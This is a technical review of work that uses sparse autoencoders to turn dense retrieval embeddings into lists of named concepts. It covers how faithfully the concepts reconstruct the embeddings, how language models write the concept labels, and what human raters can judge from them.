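# Explaining text embeddings with sparse autoencoder concepts, and what human raters can judge about them

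## From a text to a list of named concepts

Dense retrieval searches a collection of texts by meaning rather than by matching words. A neural network called the encoder turns each passage into a dense embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the whole passage. The user's query gets an embedding too, and the passages whose embeddings are closest to it come first in the results. This works well, but people can't interpret the numbers by looking at them. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to translate embeddings into short lists of named concepts using a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Two of these groups have asked people to work with the resulting concepts.

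Older search engines are easier to interpret because they represent a text by the words in it, with one dimension per word. Kang, Wang and Xiong point out in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) that users can therefore see why a document came up and change their keywords. But word matching fails when the query and passage use different terms for the same thing (cat, kitty) or the same term with different meanings (the bank of a river, a bank that lends money). These examples come from Park, Kim and Ko's *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), which also supplies most of the evidence from human raters in this report. Dense retrieval handles both kinds of mismatch much better, but its dimensions are not readable.

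### How a dense retriever ranks passages

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes the classic arrangement, which has one encoder for passages, $E_P$, and another for questions, $E_Q$. The passage encoder runs over the whole collection in advance, and the system stores the resulting vectors in an index. When a question $q$ arrives, the system embeds it and looks up the passages $p$ with the highest score

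$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p).$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Many systems use cosine similarity, which first scales both vectors to length one; if they already have that length, the two measures are equal. The encoder contains a language model that computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). To get a single vector for the text, the retriever either takes the vector at a special token that stands for the whole input or averages the vectors of all tokens.

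Much of this research uses MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of about 8.8 million passages together with search queries and judgements of which passages answer them. Papers report three scores:

- MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) takes one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none, and averages this over queries.
- Recall@1000 is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first thousand results.
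- NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives credit for relevant passages in the top ten, with more credit for higher places, and equals one for a perfect ordering.

SimLM, the retriever that Park and colleagues set out to explain, has an MRR@10 of 0.411 and a recall of 0.986 on MS MARCO's development queries.

### Why single numbers are hard to read

Park and colleagues use the scoring rule to explain why we shouldn't expect a single number in an embedding, say the 212th, to track whether a text is about medicine. Rotating every embedding in the same way, including those of queries, changes the individual numbers but leaves every dot product, cosine and ranking the same. So training an encoder only on such scores does not push it to align a concept with any particular axis.

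The more common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes it as the idea that a model encodes many more features than its representations have dimensions. This works because any one text involves only a few of the features. Each feature gets a direction in the space rather than its own axis, and the directions overlap. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to text embeddings, where a feature spreads over several dimensions and a dimension contributes to several features. A dimension or neuron that represents several unrelated features is usually called polysemantic.

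How far superposition describes real networks is an open question. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard reference, studied very small artificial networks. It expected some of its findings, such as the mix of polysemantic and single-purpose neurons, to carry over to real models, but was much less sure about the geometry. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its best-known examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe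 a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

These results are about neurons, though, not the numbers in a text embedding. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines neurons as the hidden units of a language model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector between the attention steps. The axes of these units are special because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, whereas an embedding goes straight into a dot product, where no axis is special. The rotation argument would therefore hold even if superposition turned out to be the wrong account of neurons.

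Park and colleagues also tested how interpretable the raw embedding dimensions are. They took the nine passages with the highest values on one of SimLM's 768 dimensions, added a random passage, and asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to find the added one. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 86% when the nine passages shared a latent of their sparse autoencoder and 10% expected from guessing. The raw dimensions are therefore somewhat interpretable, but much less so than the latents, at least for this model.

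### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions and not axes, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this without any instruction about which concepts to look for. It takes an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers, turns it into a much longer list $z$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

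The network learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all entries of $z$ to zero. In the work on text embeddings, it usually keeps only the largest entries, either exactly $k$ per text or $k$ per text on average. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ across a large collection of texts. The training objective also includes some extra terms that vary from study to study.

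Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its value on a given text is its activation. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$. The second equation multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's activation and adds up the results. The SAE whose latents Park and colleagues labelled has $d = 768$, $m = 24{,}576$ and $k = 32$, so one latent in 768 is active on an average text.

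As a toy example with invented values, suppose that embeddings have only three numbers and that the question "Does coffee late in the day keep people awake?" has the embedding $(2.0, 1.0, 0.1)$. The SAE has five latents and $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so the first step is to take the dot product of the embedding with each direction.

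| Latent | Direction | Dot product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee and tea | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| sleep | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| prices | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0 |
| dogs | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.74 | 0 |
| rivers | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |

The two largest values survive, and the decoder computes

$$2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 \times (0.8, -0.6, 0) = (2.0, 1.0, 0).$$

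This is the original vector except for the last number, where the SAE has lost 0.1. A reader would get the list "coffee and tea, 2.0; sleep, 1.0".

The second number of the embedding, 1.0, is the sum of 1.6 from coffee and −0.6 from sleep. A text only about prices, with an activation of 1.67 on that latent, would have the same second number, so a reader can't tell from that number alone what a text is about. "Prices" also scored 0.68 on a question that has nothing to do with prices, because its direction happens to overlap with the one for coffee. The cut at $k = 2$ removed it, but with $k = 3$ it would have appeared on the reader's list and made the rebuilt vector worse. A trained encoder learns weights that suppress much of this interference, but not necessarily all of it.

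The labels in the toy example are a convenience. A real SAE returns only numbered latents, and a language model then writes a label for each one after reading texts on which it is strongly active. Here is what comes out for an MS MARCO passage about incomes, house prices and inflation in the 1960s, one of the examples that Park and colleagues print:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960 | 5.80 |
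| Contexts of income-related financial and economic | 1.62 |
| 1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution | 1.58 |
| Economic inflation definition and causes | 1.44 |
| Salary trend reports with comparative yearly analysis | 1.35 |

The scores are activations, weighted down for latents that are active on almost every text. The third label looks out of place without the passage's title, which mentions fashion and popular culture.

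### One vector for the whole text

SAEs became popular as a tool for studying how language models work internally. Bouchacourt and Brison note in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) that these SAEs learn from activations at individual tokens in context. A researcher can therefore colour the tokens in a text that activate a latent and see, for example, that "Paris" and "Lyon" activate it but the words between them do not.

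A text embedding is a single vector for the whole text, so each latent has only one activation per text. In the toy example, "coffee and tea" had an activation of 2.0 on the question as a whole, which doesn't show whether the word "coffee" was responsible. Whoever writes the label has to work out from a handful of complete passages what made the latent active, and those passages can share many features, such as a subject, a turn of phrase, a layout, or a single word used in different senses.

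Kang and colleagues found a partial way around this. They ran the encoder on progressively longer beginnings of a document and recorded how a latent's activation changed as words were added. A jump at a particular word is a useful hint that the word contributes to the activation, but it isn't proof, because each value comes from the embedding of a different, shortened text, and the encoder may treat a word differently when the text after it is included.

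### Who has tried it, and whom they asked

Few studies have explained text embeddings this way. O'Neill and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, then used language models to write and test the concept labels. Kang and colleagues, in a 2025 conference paper, applied the approach to search, using MS MARCO passages and an embedding model from the BGE family, with a second model, MiniCPM, as a check. Neither study used human raters.

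Park and colleagues embedded the same passages, plus half a million queries, with SimLM. They were the first of these groups to show concept lists to people. Their participants were six graduate students in machine learning, none of whom co-wrote the paper. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, embedded with E5-large-v2. A language model labeled the latents, and there was no rater study. Bouchacourt and Brison, at the medical technology company Doctolib, trained SAEs on 244,600 clinical texts, embedded with three models: BGE, a medical version of BGE, and Google's Gemini embedding model. Five medical experts judged a small sample of the labels.

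Between them these groups have used four tasks to find out whether latents and labels make sense:

- Intrusion test: find the one passage that does not activate a latent among several that do. The judge sees no label.
- Activation prediction: read a label and a text, and say whether the latent is active on that text.
- Passage identification: read a concept list and pick out the passage it came from.
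- Ranking simulation: read the concept lists of a query and two passages, and say which passage the retriever ranks higher.

The six students did passage identification and ranking simulation, and the five medical experts did activation prediction. Only a language model has done the intrusion test on these embeddings.

The raters mostly did well, but it is harder to say what their success shows. For example, anyone could pick the 1960s passage out from nine random others using only the first label in its list, even if the other four labels were wrong. Success would be good evidence that the list contains enough to single out the passage, but much weaker evidence that each label describes its latent correctly, and weaker still that the retriever ranks passages for the reasons a reader would infer from the list. All four tasks have this kind of limitation, but the conclusions that success fails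 to support differ between them, so each result has to be examined for what a rater's success with a concept list shows.

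## What the autoencoder keeps and loses

A concept list describes the vector that the SAE rebuilds, but the retriever ranks passages with the original vector. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild can still change a passage's rank, and the labels won't describe it. How much is lost depends mostly on how many latents can be active at once and on what the SAE learned to preserve.

### Which latents stay active

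The simplest rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest activations of each text. Kang and colleagues used it, as did Bouchacourt and Brison. Park and colleagues used BatchTopK, a variant that pools the activations of a batch of $n$ texts and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, so a text may get more or fewer than $k$ latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced this variant for SAEs on the internal activations of language models.

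A second text in the toy example, about a river, shows the difference. Its embedding is $(-0.3, 0, 0.4)$, and its largest dot products are 0.50 with "rivers" and 0.32 with "prices". Those of the coffee question were 2.00, 1.00 and 0.68. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps two latents for each text, so the river text gets "prices" even though 0.5 times the "rivers" direction rebuilds its embedding exactly. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values from the two texts together. The river text then keeps only "rivers", which is all it needs, but the coffee question keeps three latents, including "prices", which it doesn't need. BatchTopK compares only the sizes of activations, and a large activation isn't always useful.

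The flexibility seems to help in practice. With an average of 32 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues measured lower reconstruction error than with TopK on both language models they tried, and the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch because queries arrive one at a time. Park and colleagues set this threshold to the $k$th largest activation, averaged over all texts. Concept lists therefore differ in length, and one they print from their rater study has 21 labels.

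Both rules have a side effect. A latent that misses the cut contributes nothing to the rebuilt vector, so training doesn't adjust it, and one that misses the cut on every text stays useless, or "dead". The usual remedy comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the embedding that the active latents missed. The strongest dead latents produce their own estimate $\hat{e}$ of this remainder, and training minimises

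$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2.$$

The second term gives dead latents a training signal. Park and colleagues count a latent as dead after 20 training steps, or about 82,000 texts, without activation. They use the $2k$ strongest dead latents and set $\alpha = 1/16$. Shin and Kim give 0.1 as an example value for their $\alpha$.

The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs at low $k$ even with this loss, although many of them still activated on rare occasions. Park and colleagues don't count dead latents, but they do report how many distinct latents appear in a search index built from the strongest latents of each passage. At $k = 32$ this was 11,709 out of 24,576, with up to 24 latents indexed per passage. At $k = 128$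 it was 18,679, with up to 65. Some of the missing latents may activate only weakly, or only on queries, so these numbers don't show how many were dead. They do suggest that the SAEs use considerably fewer latents in practice than they contain.

### Choosing the two sizes

There is no agreed way to choose $k$ or the number of latents $m$. A larger $k$ always helps reconstruction, but Park and colleagues found that their judge model had more trouble with the latents as $k$ rose. Too small a $k$ can also distort the concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with 5, 11 and 18 active latents on artificial data in which 11 features were active at a time on average. The SAE with 11 recovered the features exactly. With 18, some latents were mixtures, though many were still correct. With 5, every latent was affected, because the SAE blended features that tend to occur together. Nobody knows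 the right number for a passage embedding, or whether there is one, so it's hard to tell whether $k = 32$ is too high or too low.

The choices of $m$ also differ widely. Park and colleagues used 32 latents per embedding dimension. Kang and colleagues list latents numbered above 190,000, for embeddings of about the same size. Bouchacourt and Brison tried 3, 9 and 21 latents per dimension and mostly settled on 3. They chose the smallest size among those that gave about equally good search results on held-out questions from their training collection, because larger SAEs tended to overfit the training texts. Larger SAEs also usually gave worse search results on unfamiliar medical texts. For example, with BGE embeddings and $k = 128$, going from 3 to 21 latents per dimension cut NDCG@10 on MIRIAD, a set of questions about medical literature, from 71.8 to 64.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

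### How much survives

Park and colleagues trained SAEs with $k$ = 32, 48, 64 and 128 on their SimLM embeddings of MS MARCO. They measured reconstruction with the normalised mean squared error,

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding. A perfect SAE scores zero, and one that returns the average for every text scores one. They then searched with the rebuilt embeddings in place of the originals:

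| Embeddings | NMSE | MRR@10 | Recall@1000 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | – | 0.411 | 0.986 | – |
| Rebuilt, $k = 32$ | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| Rebuilt, $k = 48$ | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Rebuilt, $k = 64$ | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| Rebuilt, $k = 128$ | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of results before and after the autoencoder rebuilds the embeddings, and equals one if the order is unchanged. The values here are for the 2019 queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly retrieval competition. The 2020 values are almost the same.

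At $k = 32$, the SAE loses 19% of the variation between embeddings and a fifth of the MRR. Recall hardly changes. The relevant passage is still nearly always among the first thousand results, but it tends to rank lower. A Spearman correlation of 0.93 is compatible with this because it weights a five-place shift equally at the top and bottom of a long list, whereas users mostly care about the top. None of these scores directly measures how often the original and rebuilt embeddings rank the same passage first.

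All the concept lists that the six graduate students read came from the SAE with $k = 32$. Park and colleagues chose it because it did best on the intrusion test, but it is also the least faithful of the four SAEs, so its lists left out more of SimLM's embeddings than lists from the other three would have.

SimLM may also be a fairly favourable case. Park and colleagues repeated the training with two other retrievers, TAS-B and GTR-T5. At $k = 32$, the rebuilt embeddings kept 71% to 80% of the original NDCG@10 on the two sets of TREC queries, compared with 83% and 84% for SimLM. The SimLM SAE still performed reasonably well on texts it was not trained on. MRR@10 fell from 0.828 to 0.692 on TREC-COVID, a collection about the coronavirus, and from 0.498 to 0.444 on the nutrition questions of NFCorpus.

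Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an SAE's input contained useful information, because an SAE can accurately reconstruct embeddings that contain little of it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs on the embeddings of two trained image models with a random-weight baseline. The ranges of reconstruction quality overlapped heavily, but the baseline reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65 at classifying anatomy. The trained models' original embeddings scored about 0.91, and chance is 0.5. This is a reason to check search results as well as NMSE.

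### What a list of shared concepts leaves out of a score

The loss is easier to locate if we write out the retriever's score. Let $e_q$ and $e_p$ be the parts of the query and passage embeddings that the SAE missed. The original score is then

$$q \cdot p = \hat{q} \cdot \hat{p} + \hat{q} \cdot e_p + e_q \cdot \hat{p} + e_q \cdot e_p.$$

A concept list can explain only the first term. The explanation is incomplete if the reader looks only for concepts that the two texts share, because the directions of different latents overlap. In the toy example, the directions for "coffee and tea" and "prices" have a dot product of 0.48. If a query activates only "coffee and tea", at 2.0, and a passage activates only "prices", at 1.0, the score of the rebuilt vectors is $2.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.48 = 0.96$, even though the query and passage share no concept.

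Searching with the latents directly, without rebuilding the embeddings, removes these cross terms. Park and colleagues tried this at $k = 32$. Simply multiplying matching activations gave an MRR@10 of 0.274, against 0.328 for the rebuilt embeddings. A formula that gives less weight to very common latents, adapted from the classic word-matching score BM25, raised the figure to 0.343. This is encouraging, though they tuned the formula's parameters on the same queries they report results for. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object that the SAE was trained on the collection it was tested on, and that the results are still well below the original retriever's.

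### Training for relevance

The reconstruction loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, but some of them matter much more for search than others. Two of the groups therefore added a second loss computed on queries and documents together.

Kang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each query they take 16 relevant documents $D$, sampled from the original embedding space, and turn the retrieval scores $f$ into probabilities:

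$$P(q,d) = \frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d' \in D} e^{f(q,d')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_q \sum_{d \in D} P(q,d) \log \frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat{q},\hat{d})}.$$

Suppose two documents originally score 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the rebuilt vectors score 5 and 4, the probabilities are the same and the loss is zero. If they score 1 and 2, the order flips and the loss is 0.46. So the term penalises changes in the relative scores, but not a shift that all the documents share.

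With BGE embeddings and $k = 128$, adding the KL term raised the MRR of search on the latents alone from 0.276 to 0.331 on MS MARCO. The original embeddings score 0.361 and the rebuilt ones 0.346. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that their interpretations are genuine. The result shows that the latents carry the information that search needs, but a latent can be useful for search and still have a wrong label. The benefit also shrinks outside the training setup. On a mix of other test sets, the latents scored 0.298 against 0.370 for the original embeddings. With MiniCPM, whose embeddings are three times as long, the latents at $k = 32$ kept only about half of the original MRR on MS MARCO.

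Bouchacourt and Brison decided against copying the original scores. The training data of BGE and the Gemini embedding model are undocumented, so they couldn't assume that these models already rank medical texts well. They used relevance labels instead, from CURE, a benchmark of clinical questions and passages. Their InfoNCE loss, for a query $q$ with a relevant document $d^+$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}},$$

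where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations, the $d^-$ are other documents from the same training step, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when the relevant document is much closer to the query than the others are.

These are the results for BGE with $k = 64$, in NDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Only CURE supplied training data:

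| Test set | Original embeddings | Latents, reconstruction only | Latents, with InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 53.1 | 47.8 | 57.1 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| R2MED Biology | 12.7 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 23.1 | 22.7 |

On CURE, the autoencoder scores five points below the original when trained without the labels and four points above it when trained with them. On the other datasets, the labels make little difference, and both versions score below the original. Sparsity contributes little to the improvement on CURE, since a network of the same form without sparsity or extra latents reached 60.2 there after training on the same labels.

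### Explaining a retriever or building a new one

An SAE that outperforms the embeddings it was supposed to explain is doing more than explaining them. If a hospital wants to know why its current search engine returned a certain page, it needs an SAE trained to reconstruct that engine's embeddings, and an estimate of how much the SAE misses. An SAE that is trained on relevance labels and does the ranking itself is partly a new retriever. Its scores can be explained exactly, because the cosine between two lists of activations is a sum with one term per shared latent. But these explanations are of the SAE's own ranking, which may differ from the current engine's. Kang and colleagues' SAE falls between these two kinds, because its extra loss trains it to match the original scores.

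The human studies cover both kinds of training. Park and colleagues asked students to use an SAE trained only to reconstruct embeddings to predict what SimLM itself would do. Bouchacourt and Brison asked medical experts to judge labels from a system that had also been trained on relevance labels.

Training an SAE without relevance labels can also produce a new retriever. Clavié and colleagues trained SAEs only to reconstruct the vectors of individual tokens, before the retriever combines them into one embedding. They then added up the activations over each text and ranked the texts with BM25. On BEIR, a suite of 15 retrieval datasets, this raised the average NDCG@10 of a retriever called Contriever from 0.415 to 0.474, and that of the stronger Nomic from 0.521 to 0.526. On LIMIT, a test designed to be hard for single-vector retrievers, the share of relevant documents that Contriever found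 in the first twenty results rose from 3% to 51%. So a lot of useful information is lost between the token vectors and the usual score. If that information never reached the embedding, it had no influence on the score, and a concept list that explains the score should leave it out.

### Meaning that stays implicit in the embedding

Some meaning influences the score but is hard for an SAE to turn into a readable concept. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens with a document's central message, its possible uses and the questions it could answer. In one of their examples, a query about Marx's account of profit is paired with a passage on surplus value. The ordinary SAE found two shared concepts, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Both labels fit, but they hardly explain why this passage matches this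 query.

They address this by making such meanings explicit before the SAE processes the document. For 11,796 documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions with answers. The retriever, e5-large, embedded each of these texts. Three small networks were then trained to predict the three embeddings from the document's embedding alone, so explaining a new result requires no text generation. The SAE is trained on queries, documents and generated texts together. An explanation lists the latents active both on the query and on at least one of four vectors: the document's own embedding and its three predicted versions. For the Marx passage, the list becomes "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". The last two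 are inactive on the passage's own embedding.

Cai and colleagues had no human raters. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote the labels and also did activation prediction, where its accuracy was generally higher for Xetrieval's labels than for those of the ordinary SAE. Removing the listed concepts' directions from the document embedding also lowered the retriever's score by more, on average over seven datasets. Finally, they added the query's similarity to the three predicted vectors to the normal score and measured NDCG@10:

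| Retriever | Normal score | With predicted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| e5-small | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| e5-base | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| e5-large | 61.5 | 64.2 |
| gte-base | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| gte-large | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Snowflake | 38.3 | 51.2 |

These are averages over the seven datasets, and a few individual scores fell. The averages show that the predicted vectors contain information useful for search. But they again come from a new retriever, so they aren't evidence that the concept lists explain the old one.

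The case for the explanations is plausible but incomplete. The three networks take only the document's embedding as input, so their output must depend on information already in it. But they also learned from DeepSeek's texts which topics usually occur together. Given a passage about employers and wages, a network could activate a latent for surplus value because of that association, whether or not surplus value affected the score. The removal test is evidence against this for the listed concepts as a group, but not for any one label. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is also slightly uneven, because only Xetrieval's SAE trained on the generated texts as well. And the ordinary SAE's vague labels resemble those of the very common latents that Park and colleagues gave less weight before showing lists to their students, a step that Cai and colleagues' baseline lacks.

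## How a latent gets its label

Because an SAE has thousands of latents, researchers usually leave the labelling to a language model, the labeller. The six graduate students read labels from a fairly simple procedure. For every latent that is active on at least one MS MARCO passage, Park and colleagues picked the 30 passages with the highest activations. GPT-4.1 mini received these passages with their activations, and instructions to summarise the pattern they share. The last line of its answer had to give that pattern in one to eight words, and this line became the label. Other groups used different evidence, labellers and answer formats:

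| Study | Active texts | Inactive texts | Labeller | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 5 abstracts | Random abstracts | GPT-4o | 1–8 words |
| Kang and colleagues | Word patterns from 512 documents | None | GPT-4o mini | Keywords |
| Park and colleagues | 30 passages | None | GPT-4.1 mini | 1–8 words |
| Shin and Kim | 10 or 20 sentences | None | GPT-4o mini | 3–4 words, a description and a category, or "Unlabelable" |
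| Bouchacourt and Brison | 5 passages and 5 queries | 2 documents | MedGemma 4B | Topic, 1–2 sentences and up to 10 keywords |

Shin and Kim give ten sentences as an example in their main text, but the prompt they print has twenty.

### Only the strongest examples

All five groups use the texts with the highest activations, where the concept should be easiest to recognise. But these texts can be a small and unusual part of everything the latent responds to. Park and colleagues' SAE keeps about 32 of its 24,576 latents per passage, so over 8.8 million passages the average latent is active about 11,500 times. GPT-4.1 mini reads 30 of those passages, or about 0.25%. Suppose a latent responds strongly to epidemics and weakly to harmful events in general. The top 30 passages will all be about epidemics, so the label will be too, and it will then also appear on passages about floods.

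O'Neill and colleagues list the narrow range of activations as a limitation of their labelling. A result from Bouchacourt and Brison also suggests that labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. They had a language model estimate, from the descriptions alone, how likely each latent was to be active on a text. All the latents were active, but the average estimate was 0.45 for the five strongest on the text and 0.21 for those ranked 16th to 20th. Some of this drop may be because weaker latents concern minor parts of a text.

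In Shin and Kim's SAE, the average latent is active on about 10,000 of the 3.8 million sentences, but the median latent is active on only about 38. Ten or twenty top examples are a quarter to a half of all the sentences that activate the median latent, so the restriction to top examples matters most for more common latents.

With only five examples, the texts may happen to share a property that has nothing to do with the latent, especially if they come from the same source. The CURE collection consists of pieces of about 50,000 articles, so Bouchacourt and Brison allowed at most two pieces of any article among the examples. They also cut each text after 1,000 characters, so the labeller misses anything relevant that comes later. They skipped latents active on fewer than five passages or five queries. After a further requirement about test texts, 2,379 of the 3,072 latents in their main SAE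 remained for scoring on CURE. Park and colleagues required only one active passage, so a latent with almost no evidence behind it gets a label that looks like the others.

### Examples where the latent is inactive

A description can fit all the active texts and still be too broad. One of Park and colleagues' labels is "Informative and descriptive prose across topics", which would fit a large part of MS MARCO. The labeller received only passages on which the latent was active, and these can't show whether the latent is active on most such prose or only on a particular kind.

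O'Neill and colleagues do include such texts. They tell GPT-4o to list everything the active abstracts have in common, at several levels of generality, cross out whatever also occurs in the inactive ones, and choose the simplest concept that still fits the evidence. They report that appealing to Occam's razor clearly improved the results, but they give no figures. Bouchacourt and Brison's instructions to MedGemma follow a similar outline.

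Random inactive texts mostly help against very broad labels. Suppose a proposed label also fits 30% of the texts on which the latent is inactive. With two random inactive texts, the chance that the label wrongly fits at least one of them is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%. If the label fits only 1% of the inactive texts, the chance is 2%. To tell "kidney stones" from "kidney disease", the labeller needs to see a text about another kidney disease, and a random medical passage is unlikely to be one.

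In a TopK SAE, a latent's inactivity also doesn't prove that a text lacks its concept, because the latent is inactive whenever $k$ other latents have higher values. Bouchacourt and Brison tell MedGemma that whatever an inactive document shares with the active ones is not the reason for the activation. This rule would eliminate the right answer if the inactive document contained the concept.

In all these procedures, the labeller sees one latent at a time, so two latents can get the same label. In an example from Park and colleagues, a query activates latent 4166 and a passage activates latent 8306, and both latents are labelled "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". From the labels, a reader would think that the two texts share a latent, but they don't, unless one of the numbers is a misprint.

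### One phrase for everything

Park and colleagues' instructions work less well when the examples have no single subject. Their latent 11251 is active on the query "when does the fall start". If some of its top passages are about autumn, some about falling objects and some about waterfalls, the label "autumn" would leave out many of them. "Autumn, falling objects or waterfalls" would come close to breaking the rule against listing possible interpretations. "The word 'fall'" would be accurate, but the instructions discourage focusing on important tokens. Describing the variety itself is the easiest way to satisfy all these rules, and the actual label is "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts".

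The label "Polysemous term 'host' across diverse domains" probably came about in the same way. "Dual meaning: city name and tropical cyclone" gives both meanings but leaves out the word, presumably "hurricane" (also the name of a city in Utah). These labels aren't wrong as descriptions of a set of examples, but someone reading the concept list of a single passage wants to know which meaning occurs there, and a summary of the whole set doesn't show that.

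Other label formats make it easier to spot a latent that mixes themes. Bouchacourt and Brison allow a label to name two themes if the examples split, or to state that no theme covers them all. Kang and colleagues use keywords that don't have to form a phrase, so the mixture is easy to see in a list like "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". But keywords can be vague in other ways. The latent labeled "health, nutrition, immune, disease, metabolism" is among the top five for queries about prisms in eyeglasses, the characteristics of the eucalyptus and coughs in children.

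Shin and Kim go furthest in letting the labeller decline to label a latent. They tell GPT-4o mini to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences have no common theme, and not to force a label onto a weak pattern. This precaution is sensible, but it's hard to tell how well it worked, because they report that most latents received a coherent label without saying how many did not. They also labelled only latents whose directions had little overlap with the others on average, so even an exact figure would not describe the whole SAE.

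The labeller doesn't refuse every mixture either. One label in their results is "Rosetta & Rose Entities", for sentences that include one about translation software and one about a school called Rosemont. The label is apparently based on a few shared letters. Refusing can also lose useful information. Shin and Kim's table of labels that they call human-interpreted includes "'Ajax' (Polysemantic)", with a note that the latent responds to a football club, a ship and a Greek hero. A labeller that followed the instructions for mixed examples would have written "Unlabelable" instead.

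### Finding the words responsible

Kang and colleagues didn't ask the labeller to read whole documents. They first processed the 512 documents with the highest activations using Neuron-to-Graph, a method from research on neurons in language models. It needs an activation for each position in the text, which is why they embedded progressively longer beginnings of each document. Neuron-to-Graph works as follows:

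1. Find the tokens that activate the neuron strongly.
2. Remove the surrounding words that matter less for the activation.
3. Replace the important tokens with likely substitutes, and keep the variants on which the activation stays high.
4. Combine the resulting patterns in a trie, a tree in which sequences with a shared part also share a branch.

GPT-4o mini then summarised each trie as a few keywords. This method tests which words matter by changing the text, whereas the other labellers have to guess from complete examples. But the labeller sees fragments without much context, and some of the results are strange. For the query "best wr in nfl history", one of the top latents has the label "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the trie rather than American football.

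Other labels seem to have the same problem. Kang and colleagues list 18 sample latents from their SAE for the MiniCPM embedding model, and five of the labels consist mostly of words such as "patterns", "signals" and "activation". One or two of these latents may respond to passages about nerve cells. For the rest, it is more likely that GPT-4o mini found no clear subject and repeated terms from its task.

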